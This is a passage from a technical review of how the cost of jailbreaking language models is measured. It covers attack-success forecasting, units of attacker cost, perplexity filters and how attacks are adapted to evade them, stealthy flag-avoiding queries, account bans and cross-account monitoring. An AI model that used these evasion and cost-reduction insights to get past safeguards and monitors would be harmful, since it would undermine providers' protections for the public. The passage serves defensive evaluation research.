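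The mean matters to an attacker who wants to achieve every goal, because multiplying it by the number of goals gives the total effort. The median and the ASR@k curve are more informative for an attacker who wants any one harmful answer, or most of them.

### Where forecasts break down

All of these formulas assume that each attempt is an independent draw. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their own experiments had violated this assumption, because the attack sent an identical prompt each time and they had set the target model to answer without randomness. The 100 attempts were in effect one attempt repeated. They switched the randomness on and ran everything again. To check for this problem, they recommend dividing the number of distinct replies to each request by the number of attempts. In their corrected runs, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1. A low ratio isn't always a fault,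 since a filter that returns the same refusal every time also produces one.

Attempts can also be partly correlated. When Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had already worked once, the prompts worked again only about 30% of the time. For most requests, that is still far above the success rate of a new random variation. Ten replies to one prompt are therefore not equivalent to one reply to each of ten prompts, and testers should state which they counted.

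The assumed distribution of difficulty matters more in longer forecasts. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes that repeated sampling follows a power law with a fixed exponent. In tests on small open models, mostly with random noise added to the model's internal representation of the prompt, the exponent kept rising with the number of attempts, in one model from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 at several hundred. Biroli replaces the Beta distribution with one that has fewer goals with success rates extremely close to zero. On two Qwen models, both methods used results from 100 attempts to forecast the share of goals still unbroken after 10,000. The Beta forecasts were off by factors of about 1.7 and 1.9, compared with about 1.2 for Biroli's. On the smaller model, the two methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts.

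So there is fair support for forecasting success at ten times as many attempts as the tester made, at least for simple attacks on a few models, but much less for forecasting it at a hundred times as many. Biroli also shows that a short list of goals distorts the curve at high numbers of attempts. Once only the hardest request on the list has yet to succeed, the average follows that request's exponential curve and appears to speed up, but an attacker with different goals would see no such change.

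These models don't cover attackers who learn between attempts. PAIR rewrites its prompt based on the last reply, so its tenth attempt may be much more likely to succeed than its first. It may also be less likely to succeed if the attack has no new approaches left, as TAP's shrinking number of new successes against Fable 5.1 suggests. The rounds that Xiu and colleagues counted also build on one another, so they show how uneven the effort is but can't be used to fit the SABER law. An attacker may also switch methods, and a forecast from the first attack alone would miss the effect. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a long series of example conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, the number of attempts needed to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274.

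Finally, some goals may have a success probability of exactly zero, for example because a filter blocks every version of the request. The Beta distribution rules this out, so SABER always predicts that success will approach 100% in the end. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a share π of the goals is unbreakable:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α))

If a fraction π of goals resists every attempt, the success rate levels off at 1 − π. Defense B is the extreme case, where π is 90% and the attacker achieves every other goal on the first attempt.

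π is hard to estimate because a finite test can't distinguish an impossible goal from a very hard one. If 100 attempts at a goal all fail, its success probability per attempt could still be about 3%, by the usual 95% confidence limit. After 10,000 failures, it could still be about 0.03%. In Biroli's tests with stricter judging, up to 43 of 400 requests had not succeeded after 10,000 attempts, and the data don't show how many would have succeeded with more.

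Judge errors can hide a ceiling on attack success or create a false one. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. Keyword matching counted all 50 as successful at least once, while Qwen3-30B counted only half. Hughes and colleagues attribute the apparent plateaus for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 in their Best-of-N experiments to false successes. The search stopped as soon as the automated judge reported a success, and when human reviewers later rejected some of those successes, the requests counted as failures although the attack had attempts left.

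## In what unit should the attacker's cost be counted?

A curve of success against attempts counts every attempt equally, but attempts can differ greatly in the resources they use. *OpenRT* (2026), a framework for automated red teaming, recorded how many calls and tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) different attacks used against GPT-5.2. AutoDAN made about eight times as many calls as Crescendo (9,406 against 1,161) but used fewer tokens (5.14 million against 6.11 million).

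The attacker frontier records target calls separately from the attacker's other costs, but those other costs still need a unit, and many tests report only one kind of cost. Four units are in use:

| Unit | Who bears the cost | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | The attacker, through charges, rate limits and the risk of a ban | The length of each call, helper models, human work |
| Computation | Whoever runs each model (for a closed target, the provider) | Prices, rate limits, detection, human work |
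| Money | The attacker, unless the account is free or stolen | Usually human work and equipment the attacker already has |
| Expert hours | The people who design and steer the attack | Machine costs, differences in skill |

### Computation

*Risk Under Pressure* counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs on decimal numbers. It uses a standard approximation for a language model with N parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, that processes L tokens:

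FLOPs for one pass ≈ 2 × N × L

The study covers three attacks: JailBroken, which uses ready-made templates; PAIR, which uses a helper model; and GCG, which uses gradients computed from the target's weights. Four quantities determine what one step of each attack costs:

- R = 2 × the target's parameters × the tokens in its reply
- J = 2 × the judge's parameters × the tokens the judge reads
- H = 2 × the helper's parameters × the tokens the helper processes
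- O = 2 × the target's parameters × the tokens in the prompt under construction

A JailBroken step costs R + J, a PAIR step costs R + J + H, and a GCG step costs R + J + 131 × O. The last term is large because GCG runs 128 candidate prompts through the target at every step, and the gradient calculation adds the equivalent of three more passes.

Each attack gets up to ten steps per request and stops at its first success. For each step limit, the researchers calculate the share of requests on which the attack succeeded and the average computation it used per request. Plotting the success rate against the average computation gives a *risk-compute curve*, which is an ASR@k curve with computation instead of attempts on the horizontal axis.

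Two numbers summarize the curve. *Compute to 50% risk* is the average computation per request at the first step limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. It is infinite if the attack never reaches that success rate. *Average efficiency* is the area under the curve divided by the largest average computation. This definition should give the curve's average height, a unitless number between 0 and 1, but the paper reports values per TFLOP (a trillion FLOPs) that are far too small to be average heights. For one model on which JailBroken succeeded on every request, the value is 0.053. The calculation evidently differs from the definition, so compute to 50% risk is safer to use.

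The researchers tested ten open models from three families, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and repeated each test with ten random seeds. The table gives the compute to 50% risk, in TFLOPs, for four of the models on 200 HarmBench requests, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
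| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | never reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Increasing the model's size from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters multiplied the cost of the gradient attack by 20, but that of the template attack by only 2.8. The researchers conclude that a larger model is much better protected against attacks that need a lot of computation, but not against those that need little.

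Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. The training raised the cost of PAIR by 43% and of JailBroken by 16%, but the success rate of GCG, a gradient attack, rose from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest this may be because the safety training used harmful prompts in ordinary language, while GCG finds strings of text unlike anything in that training. The original model resists PAIR better when the attacker uses little computation, but the safety-trained model resists it better when the attacker uses more.

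### Does the computation measure robustness?

The formula makes larger targets look more robust even if they aren't. Computation per pass is proportional to the number of parameters, and the 7B model is about 15 times the size of the 0.5B one. An attack that needed the same number of steps on both would therefore require about 15 times as much target-model computation on the larger one. This size difference accounts for most of the 20-fold increase for GCG.

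In a black-box attack, the provider runs the target and the attacker pays whatever the provider charges. GCG needs the target's weights, so the attacker has to do that computation. An attacker without the weights can run GCG on a small open model and send the resulting prompts to the real target. When the researchers tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B as the stand-in and Qwen3-8B as the target, success leveled off at 15%. The computation needed for the optimization then depends on the size of the stand-in, not the target.

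The judge's compute is also hard to reconcile with the reported figures. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads an average of about 2,000 tokens per verdict. One verdict should then take 2 × 8 billion × 2,000 operations, or about 32 TFLOPs. But the paper reports that reaching half the requests with JailBroken on the smallest model takes 8.2 TFLOPs in total, about a quarter of the compute for one verdict.

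The totals also don't make sense unless they include the judge's compute. Each of the smallest model's replies takes at most about 0.3 TFLOPs, so even ten would take only about 3 TFLOPs. If JailBroken's total came only from the target's replies, it should have risen about 15-fold with model size, unless the larger model took far fewer steps to break or gave much shorter replies.

Most likely, the totals do include the judge, but it processed only about 500 tokens at a time. The paper's appendix supports this: the judge received at most 1,000 characters of the request and 1,500 of the reply. Judging 500 tokens takes 8 TFLOPs. JailBroken's 8.2 TFLOPs on the smallest model would then be a single step, with nearly all the compute used by the judge, and its 22.8 TFLOPs on the 7B model would be about two steps. By the same calculation, GCG also went from about one step to a little over two.

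If this is right, the number of steps needed to succeed on half the requests roughly doubled for both attacks. The difference between 20 times and 2.8 times then comes mostly from how much computation the formula assigns to each step. The larger model resists GCG better, but the success rates after ten steps (73% for GCG and 94% for JailBroken) are clearer evidence of this than the computation figures. Counting the judge's computation is also debatable, because an attacker can read the reply instead.

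Comparisons between models of the same size avoid the first problem. The study includes four versions of Tulu 3, an open 8B model, from successive stages of training. To reach 50% risk, JailBroken needed 9.2 TFLOPs on the base model, 52.4 after training on example answers, 40.9 after training on preferences between answers, and 25.7 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. So the later stages undid part of the protection. But the ordinary success rates (100%, 50%, 67% and 90%) rank the four versions in the same order, and they also show the effect of safety training on Qwen3-4B.

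FLOPs are more useful for comparing different attacks on one target. GCG, PAIR and JailBroken all had a 100% success rate against the Tulu 3 base model, but to succeed on half the requests, GCG needed 59.3 TFLOPs, PAIR 11.2 and JailBroken 9.2. Even GCG needed little compute in absolute terms. Running it for ten steps on each of 200 requests took at most about ten hours on one graphics card, or three minutes per request.

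Researchers have ranked attacks differently even when using the same unit. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, used FLOPs as the attacker's budget and found that attacks based on optimization did much better than attacks written by language models. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (2026) also compares attacks by computation, but finds prompt-based techniques more efficient than optimization. The categories may be too broad for either conclusion to hold generally. When Boreiko and colleagues adapted each attack to get past a filter for unnatural text, two optimization attacks averaged 82% and 24% success across ten models.

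Boreiko and colleagues also warn against treating an attack's high compute requirements as proof of a good defense. If a filter forces the attacker to run a large model on every candidate prompt, testers may fail to break it only because they lack the resources for a thorough search. This is partly why Boreiko and colleagues chose a filter that takes very little compute to run.

### Target calls

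*Fair ASR* rejects FLOPs as the main unit for black-box attacks because outsiders usually don't know how much computation a closed model uses. A single total also hides where the computation runs, which matters to an attacker because computation on the target may involve many visible queries, while nobody sees what runs on a private computer. Calls to the target are easy to count, every black-box attack needs them, and providers limit them.

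The researchers tested 11 attacks on five models, with up to 100 calls to the target per request. Refusals, blocked replies and exploratory queries all count toward this shared limit, and ten replies returned together count as ten calls. Calls to a helper model are counted separately.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking of two attacks, TAP and Best-of-N, depended on the number of calls allowed per request. With 5 calls, TAP succeeded on 60.5% of the HarmBench requests and Best-of-N on 43.5%. With 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 91.5% and Best-of-N on 96.0%. The second gap is only 9 requests out of 200, but the same reversal appears in the average over all five models on another set of requests, JailbreakBench. There, TAP led 36.4% to 27.2% at 5 calls, the two tied at 30, and Best-of-N led 78.6% to 71.6% at 100.

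The reversal doesn't happen on every target. On GPT-4o, TAP was still far ahead after 100 calls, succeeding on 85.0% of HarmBench requests compared with 54.5% for the other attack. A tester therefore needs the whole curve for the target being tested.

*Fair ASR* also computes frontiers of target calls and attacker calls. For each level of success, it finds the smallest target-call budget that gets an attack there and the average number of attacker calls used under that budget. These are the results for attacks with a helper model on Llama-3.1-8B, using JailbreakBench:

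| Attack | Target calls for 60% success | Attacker calls | Target calls for 90% success | Attacker calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 1 | 17.5 | 4 | 30.3 |
| TAP | 8 | 16.6 | 89 | 58.5 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 11 | 7.5 | 82 | 20.0 |
| PAIR | 13 | 7.1 | not reached | – |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 14 | 17.2 | not reached | – |
| GPTFuzzer | 53 | 29.6 | not reached | – |

At 60% success, the first four attacks form the frontier. An attacker worried about the provider noticing would choose ReNeLLM, and one with a slow or expensive helper model would choose PAIR. At 90%, only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming remain, because TAP needs more calls of both kinds than either.

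In these frontiers, the target-call figure is a maximum while the attacker-call figure is an average, so the two columns don't measure cost in quite the same way. The attacker-call figure also excludes the runs of a separate filter that ReNeLLM applies to its own prompts.

The frontiers also exclude attacks that don't use a helper model, and including one of these, CodeAttack, would change them a great deal. CodeAttack is a set of eight ready-made templates that succeeded on 95% of the same requests on the same model, with at most eight target calls and no attacker calls. It dominates every attack in the table except ReNeLLM at both levels of success. But *Fair ASR* acknowledges that it doesn't count the work of writing the templates, the number of tokens or the price of calls.

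A new attack can also move the frontier considerably. The same researchers built one, ReCode, and tested it on GPT-5, a 2025 model, with 20 target calls per request. ReCode succeeded on 85% of the requests and averaged 7.2 attacker calls, while ReNeLLM succeeded on 31% and averaged 26.0.

### The case against counting calls

*Risk Under Pressure* objects that budgets in queries or steps treat very different amounts of computation as equal. By its formula, a GCG step uses about 50 times as much of the target's computation as a JailBroken step at typical text lengths, though each ends in a single reply. *Jailbreaking the Matrix* (2026), which describes another white-box attack, reports visible replies per success and FLOPs per success separately, because the count of replies leaves out the many passes the attack makes inside the model.

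This objection is strong for white-box attacks, but *Fair ASR* covers only black-box ones, where the attacker doesn't pay for the target's computation directly. The objection has more force for helper models, because a call to a small open model costs much less than a call to a leading commercial one, so totals of attacker calls from different papers aren't comparable. *Fair ASR* therefore gives every attack that needs a helper the same 7B model, but switching to another 7B helper still raised AutoDAN's average success on HarmBench from 27.7% to 49.0%.

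*Risk Under Pressure* also argues that FLOPs can be converted into energy, time or money by multiplying by a factor that depends on the hardware or contract, so rankings by FLOPs should stay the same in those units. This is true if the same factor applies to all the computation. But a black-box attacker typically faces at least two factors, the provider's price for the target and the cost of running the helper, so an attack that relies mostly on its helper could rank differently in dollars than in FLOPs.

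The unit can change which attack is best. Biroli analyzes an attacker who can either send a new random variation of a prompt or ask for another reply to a variation already sent. If each counts as one attempt, the attacker should always send a new variation. If the unit is FLOPs, asking for another reply takes less computation because the model has already processed the prompt. When processing a prompt takes as much computation as generating a reply, the best plan in Biroli's fitted model is about four replies per variation. When processing takes four times as much computation as generating, it is about nine.

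Dividing the attacker's budget with a defense by the budget without it gives a ratio that has no unit but still depends on the unit in which the budgets were counted. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average budget spent per goal by the ASR to get the budget per successful jailbreak, then divides the result for a defended model by the result for the undefended one. Suppose a defense raises the number of target calls per success from 2 to 20 and the number of attacker calls from 10 to 12. The ratio is 10 if the budget is counted in target calls, but only 1.2 if it is counted in attacker calls.

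### Money

Money can combine target calls, helper models and computing time in one total. It also makes the result easy to compare with what an attack might be worth. *AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research organization FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in an area such as chemical weapons or hacking. Its estimate of the cost of finding one is roughly:

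price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried before success

A candidate is a combination of known jailbreak techniques. The imagined attacker tests candidates in random order, each on 8 requests first. Any candidate that works on at least half of these gets a full test of 103 requests, including the first 8. If a share s of candidates pass the first test, the average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + 95s. If s is 10%, the average is 17.5 attempts, compared with 103 for an attacker who fully tests every candidate. The full formula also raises the cost when the successful candidates are near-copies of each other, because ten versions of one trick are harder to find by chance than ten different tricks.

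In tests from July 2026, FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for chemical weapons would cost $102 for Grok 4.5 and $307 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Without the first test, the estimates were $719 and about $3,300. The estimates therefore depend heavily on how sensibly the attacker spends, although the models ranked the same under every setting FAR.AI tried.

No candidate was universal against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and the report puts the cost of finding one at more than $14,200 for each model. This is a 95% confidence bound for random search through one collection of techniques, so an attacker with a better method might pay less. The formula includes each model's price per attempt, but the report gives the same bound for Grok 4.5 on biological weapons, so the bound doesn't seem to reflect those prices.

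Measuring cost in dollars makes it depend on the model's price, much as measuring it in FLOPs makes it depend on the model's size. A developer could double the estimated cost of a jailbreak by doubling the model's price, without improving its safeguards. The effect seems modest in this case. Across all five areas of harm, a universal jailbreak cost an average of $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or 4.8 times as much. The same 1,000 random candidates included 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini, which accounts for a factor of 3.5. The remaining factor of 1.4 comes from different spending per candidate.

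A study that counts only the cost of the attacker's helper model may miss most of what a black-box attack costs. *AMT-X* (2026) reports an average cost of $0.067 per attack across six targets, with about two thirds going to the targets' providers and the rest to the helper model.

Published cost totals vary in what they include. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a price for the model that writes its attacks, but not for the models that analyze earlier results or for training rounds on the researchers' own hardware. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), which measures the cost of AI agents doing security work, counts model use and paid lookups but not servers, storage or human analysts' time.

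### Expert hours

Human work can matter more than any of the machine costs. FAR.AI had one experienced red-teamer assemble 500 candidates from the techniques used in the random search. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These success rates were 12 times those of the random search for Grok and 26 times for Gemini. The dollar estimates cover only random search by an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they leave out both the benefit and the cost of this expertise.

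For the easiest targets, wages would probably make up most of the total. At an assumed $100 an hour, the $58 average for Grok 4.5 pays for 35 minutes of an expert's time. For hard targets, the time people need to find a jailbreak may be the most informative figure. The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reports expert hours for this reason.

A count of hours also depends on which work the tester includes. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026), a study from data protection rather than AI security, testers tried two approaches to re-identifying people in anonymized search data. One took 153 hours and produced 93 hits, and the other took 32 hours and produced none. Planning took another 98 hours. On average, each hit took 1.6 hours counting only the successful approach, 2.0 counting both approaches, and 3.0 counting planning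 as well. The testers also used 591 million tokens, which the hours don't reflect.

The highest figure is the best estimate for an attacker starting from nothing, who has to plan and doesn't know which approach will fail. The lowest is a closer estimate for someone who has read about the successful approach and copies it. The same applies to jailbreaks. The hours experts spend finding one measure how hard the first break is, but once the method is public, other attackers may need only a few minutes.

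## How does the chance of being detected change the frontier?

An attacker who gets caught may lose an account or be reported to the police. The frontier includes this risk as r, the probability of detection. Researchers call an attack "detectable" if a single input looks abnormal, like a request followed by a string of random characters, or if a series of queries exposes the attacker, even if each query looks normal. For example, a fluent prompt resent 500 times with small changes would pass a check for strange text, but anyone who saw all 500 together would be suspicious.

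### Inputs that look abnormal

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a statistical model of language, and a developer can reject inputs that score too high. Boreiko and colleagues built a deliberately simple filter of this kind in 2024. They counted how often each pair of neighboring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of web pages, books, research papers, online discussions and computer code. The probability that token b follows token a is then:

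P(b | a) = occurrences of "a b" ÷ occurrences of a

They add 1 to each pair's count, so that a pair missing from the collection doesn't get a probability of zero.

The filter slides a window of eight tokens along the input. Eight tokens form seven neighboring pairs, and the window's perplexity is the geometric mean of 1 ÷ P over those pairs:

perplexity = (1/P₁ × 1/P₂ × … × 1/P₇)^(1/7)

An input fails if the perplexity of any window reaches the threshold of 38,276. When every pair in a window has a probability of one in 1,000, the perplexity is 1,000 and the text passes. If one of the seven pairs is much rarer, say one in ten million, the perplexity rises only to about 3,700, so an odd name or a typing error does not make the text fail. When all seven pairs have a probability of one in 100,000, the perplexity is 100,000 and the text fails. Boreiko and colleagues chose the threshold so that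 99.9% of ordinary text passes, and 99.9% of the prompts in a separate collection of instructions also passed.

The researchers tested five attacks on ten open models with 300 HarmBench requests. One of the attacks, PRS, searches for effective token strings as GCG does, and both usually produce gibberish. The filter reduced the success of both to almost nothing. The researchers then modified all five attacks to use only text that passes the filter.

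| Attack | Average success, no filter | Average success, filter on, attack adapted |
|---|---|---|
| PRS | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | 10% | 10% |

The filter lowers the strongest attack's success rate by 7 percentage points, but a tester with only the original versions of the attacks would have concluded that the filter defeats it. The filter had a larger effect on some models. On Llama 2 7B, with a smaller set of 50 requests, PRS's success rate fell from 90% to 62%, and the attack needed about 50% more computation.

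A stricter threshold gives more protection but wrongly rejects more ordinary text. When the filter rejected one ordinary text in 20, 50 times as many as before, PRS had difficulty exceeding a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B.

The 99.9% figure also holds only for text like the mostly English text it was measured on. Boreiko and colleagues translated the HarmBench requests into other languages and ran them through the filter, which measures only how common the wording is. It rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 38% of the French translations, 69% of the Finnish ones and none of the Chinese ones.

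A filter like this limits which attacks can be on the frontier, but it doesn't necessarily put the attacker at risk. An attacker who knows how the filter works can run the same check privately and send only text that passes, so r can stay at zero. Attackers have less control when they can learn the verdict only by sending a query.

### Trading flagged queries for unflagged ones

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, studied this situation for image filters. The attacker has a forbidden picture and looks for a slightly altered version that the filter accepts, seeing only the verdict on each try. Earlier research had measured the cost of such attacks by the total number of queries. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is incomplete, because a platform hardly notices an accepted picture but may restrict an account after a few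 flagged ones. They write the cost as:

cost = total queries × c₀ + flagged queries × c_flagged

c₀ is the cost of any query, and c_flagged is the extra cost when a query is flagged. One estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, is that a flag costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary query.

The existing attacks did not account for this difference, and between 50% and 84% of their queries were flagged. One reason is that many of them repeatedly search for the boundary between accepted and flagged versions of a picture by halving the distance, and about half of those queries are flagged. The paper's title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can be dropped without breaking. With only one egg, the solution is to start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time.

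Suppose the boundary is at one of 1,000 steps. Repeatedly halving the range finds it in about 10 queries, of which about 5 are flagged. Going step by step from the accepted side causes only one flag but can take 1,000 queries. Taking large steps and then small ones causes two flags and takes at most about 63 queries.

The researchers tested the idea on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. RayS is an existing attack, and the other row shows their stealthier version of it.

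| Attack | Total queries | Flagged | Unflagged | Accounts needed at 7 flags each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RayS | 225 | 172 | 53 | 25 |
| Stealthy RayS | 311 | 79 | 232 | 12 |

The paper reports a 21% increase in total queries, but these counts give 38%. The detector didn't penalize anyone, so the account figures are calculated from Meta's rule of restricting an account after seven violations.

The stealthy version makes 86 more queries but avoids 93 flags. By the cost formula, it is cheaper if a flag costs at least 0.92 times as much as an ordinary query, as it almost certainly does on a platform that bans people.

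The trade is much worse for attacks that limit the overall change to the picture, rather than the largest change to any part of it as RayS does. The stealthiest versions of these attacks cut flags by a factor of only 1.5 to 1.8 and made 350 to 1,400 times as many queries. The paper's figures for one of them, HopSkipJump, imply about 3,300 extra queries for every flag avoided. That is within the estimated range for the cost of a flag, so the trade would be worthwhile on some platforms and not on others.

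Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that the stealthy attacks treat unflagged queries as free. In their example, an attack makes a million unflagged queries and 100 flagged ones on X (formerly Twitter), which allows each account 2,400 posts a day and might suspend it after ten violations. The flagged queries would use up 10 accounts, and the unflagged ones about 400 if the attacker opens a new account at each daily limit instead of waiting.

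The method works for any cost ratio. If a flagged query costs c times as much as an unflagged one, the search divides the remaining distance in the proportion 1 to c, with the shorter part on the accepted side. This is ordinary halving when c is 1 and the step-by-step search when c is infinite. When c is 1,000, halving costs about 2.5 times as much as the new search.

Salmani and colleagues also changed how the attacks choose a direction for altering the picture. For the same total cost, this made the alterations about 40% smaller when a flag cost 100 or 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query, but only slightly smaller when it cost 2 or 5 times as much. Their attacks also beat the best of the 2023 stealthy attacks of this type when only flags counted, so the 2023 attack was no longer on the frontier even by the measure it was designed for.

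The right ratio differs between platforms, and outsiders can rarely determine it. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both the total number of queries and the number flagged, so that readers can apply their own ratio. They also suggest measuring a defense by the number of flags an attack triggers before it succeeds.

### What a ban costs the attacker

Flags matter more when they close accounts. Suppose a provider flags each attempt with probability f, and a flag blocks the attempt and closes the account. Attempts that aren't flagged succeed with probability p. Each account then ends in either a success or a closure, and the chance that it ends in a success is:

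(1 − f) × p ÷ [f + (1 − f) × p]

With f = 5% and p = 2%, this is 0.019 ÷ 0.069, or 27.5%. The attacker therefore needs about 3.6 accounts on average (1 ÷ 0.275).

| Chance of a flag per attempt | Success per attempt | Success before the account closes | Average accounts needed | Average attempts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98% | 66.4% | 1.5 | 50.5 |
| 5% | 1.9% | 27.5% | 3.6 | 52.6 |
| 20% | 1.6% | 7.4% | 13.5 | 62.5 |
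| 50% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 51 | 100 |

Raising the flag rate from 5% to 20% lowers the success rate per attempt only slightly, from 1.9% to 1.6%, and increases the number of attempts by only 19%. But it raises the number of accounts the attacker needs from 3.6 to 13.5. A tester who reported only success, or success relative to the number of target calls, would miss most of the improvement.

The example assumes that attempts are independent, that the attacker loses only the account, and that the provider can't connect a new account with an old one. If the provider could connect them, the attacker might be blocked after the first closure, and the third column would then give the overall chance of success.

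### False alarms

A monitor that flags everything catches every attacker, so judging a monitor requires both its detection rate and its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases it flags.

Even a low false-alarm rate makes it impractical to close accounts after a single flag. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages, the same rate as the perplexity filter on ordinary text. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages then has a 63% chance of losing the account. If the provider waits for seven flags, the chance falls to about 1 in 12,000. These risks are probably higher for users such as nurses and security engineers, who ask far more suspicious-looking questions than most people. But waiting for seven flags also helps the attacker. At a flag rate of 20%, the average number of accounts needed falls from 13.5 to 2.4, and at 5% it falls from 3.6 to 1.1.

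*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports detection together with false alarms. It studies attackers who split a hacking task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. An ordinary monitor judges each conversation separately. The paper's monitor also groups similar conversations from different accounts and has a language model review the suspicious groups. The two were compared on simulated traffic with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. When both were set to wrongly refuse 1.47% of harmless conversations, the new monitor caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns and the ordinary one caught 55%.

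Either monitor can catch more campaigns if the provider accepts more false alarms. To catch 85% of campaigns, the new monitor had to refuse 4.3% of harmless conversations, while the ordinary one had to refuse 9%. Reporting only the 85% would make them look equally good. With fewer harmless conversations, ten for each harmful one, the new monitor caught between 81% and 87% of campaigns at false-alarm rates of 2.4% to 3.1%.

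The timing of detection also matters, since an alarm may do little good after the attack has succeeded. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues therefore count the harmful steps an attacker completes before the monitor intervenes. They found that monitoring across accounts catches attacks about 30% earlier.

These false-alarm rates would be very high for a large service. Suppose 100 of every million conversations are harmful and a monitor catches two thirds of them with a false-alarm rate of 1.47%. It would flag about 67 harmful conversations and 14,700 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 220 would be correct. A provider could use such flags to choose cases for closer review, but not to close accounts automatically.

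Precision, the share of flags that are correct, also depends on the attacker's behavior. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) reports that precision fell as attackers mixed more harmless queries in with the harmful ones. Letting a language model see up to 30 of a user's most suspicious past queries, instead of one query at a time, improved its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful case higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It covers every false-alarm rate, including ones that no provider would accept, so it can't replace a detection rate at a stated false-alarm rate.

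Published ban counts are of little use for estimating either rate. Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) reports 1.1 million closed accounts for the second half of 2024, with 36,000 appeals and 1,500 reversals. The reversals amount to about 4% of appeals and 0.14% of bans. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, because some wrongly banned users never appeal and the figures don't include the number of innocent users who kept their accounts. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million bans for the second half of 2025, and Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The nearly eightfold rise could come from more misuse, stricter enforcement or the same people repeatedly opening new accounts.

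### Cheap accounts and rehearsed attacks

Closing accounts is a weak deterrent if new ones are easy to get. In the example with a 20% flag rate, the attacker loses 12.5 accounts on average before succeeding. Replacing them takes 37.5 hours if identity checks mean each new account takes three hours to open, but only about an hour if each takes five minutes. The monitoring is equally good in both cases, so testers need to measure how hard it is to open an account as well as how often accounts are closed.

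*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting account bans as lost time. The developer tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds a penalty to their recorded time. It doesn't actually ban them, because that would leave them less time to look for jailbreaks and make the results more erratic. A separate team sets the penalty by finding out how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. For methods that would be illegal to try, the developer relies on expert judgment. The result is a curve of harmful requests fulfilled against time spent, including the time added for bans.

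Tests on accounts exempt from bans can make an attack look very cheap. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that was hard to stop in single interactions but drew many flags during its development. On exempt accounts, development took 660,000 to 800,000 queries and cost about $210 to $330 per target. An ordinary attacker would also have to pay to replace banned accounts, which could easily cost more than the queries.

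Monitoring across accounts makes new accounts less useful to attackers. Six people spent two months attacking the monitor built by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, with full knowledge of how it worked. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity accumulated in other sessions, because the attackers reused variations of the same prompts after switching accounts. But the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and a patient attacker can still disguise the connection between the pieces of an attack. Defenses that follow one user over time are more exposed to account switching, because they need to know which queries come from the same person.

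An attacker can avoid most flags by developing the attack on another model and sending only the finished version to the target. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such transfer attacks cause no flags during development but succeed less often, because they aren't fitted to the target. This is consistent with *Risk Under Pressure*, where success leveled off at 15% in an experiment with a small stand-in model. On the frontier, a transfer attack trades some success for a detection risk near zero, which suits an attacker who wants any harmful answer but not one who needs a particular answer.

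Developing a jailbreak takes expert hours and can get the developer flagged, but people who copy it skip that stage. Testers should therefore report flags raised while finding an attack separately from those raised while using it.

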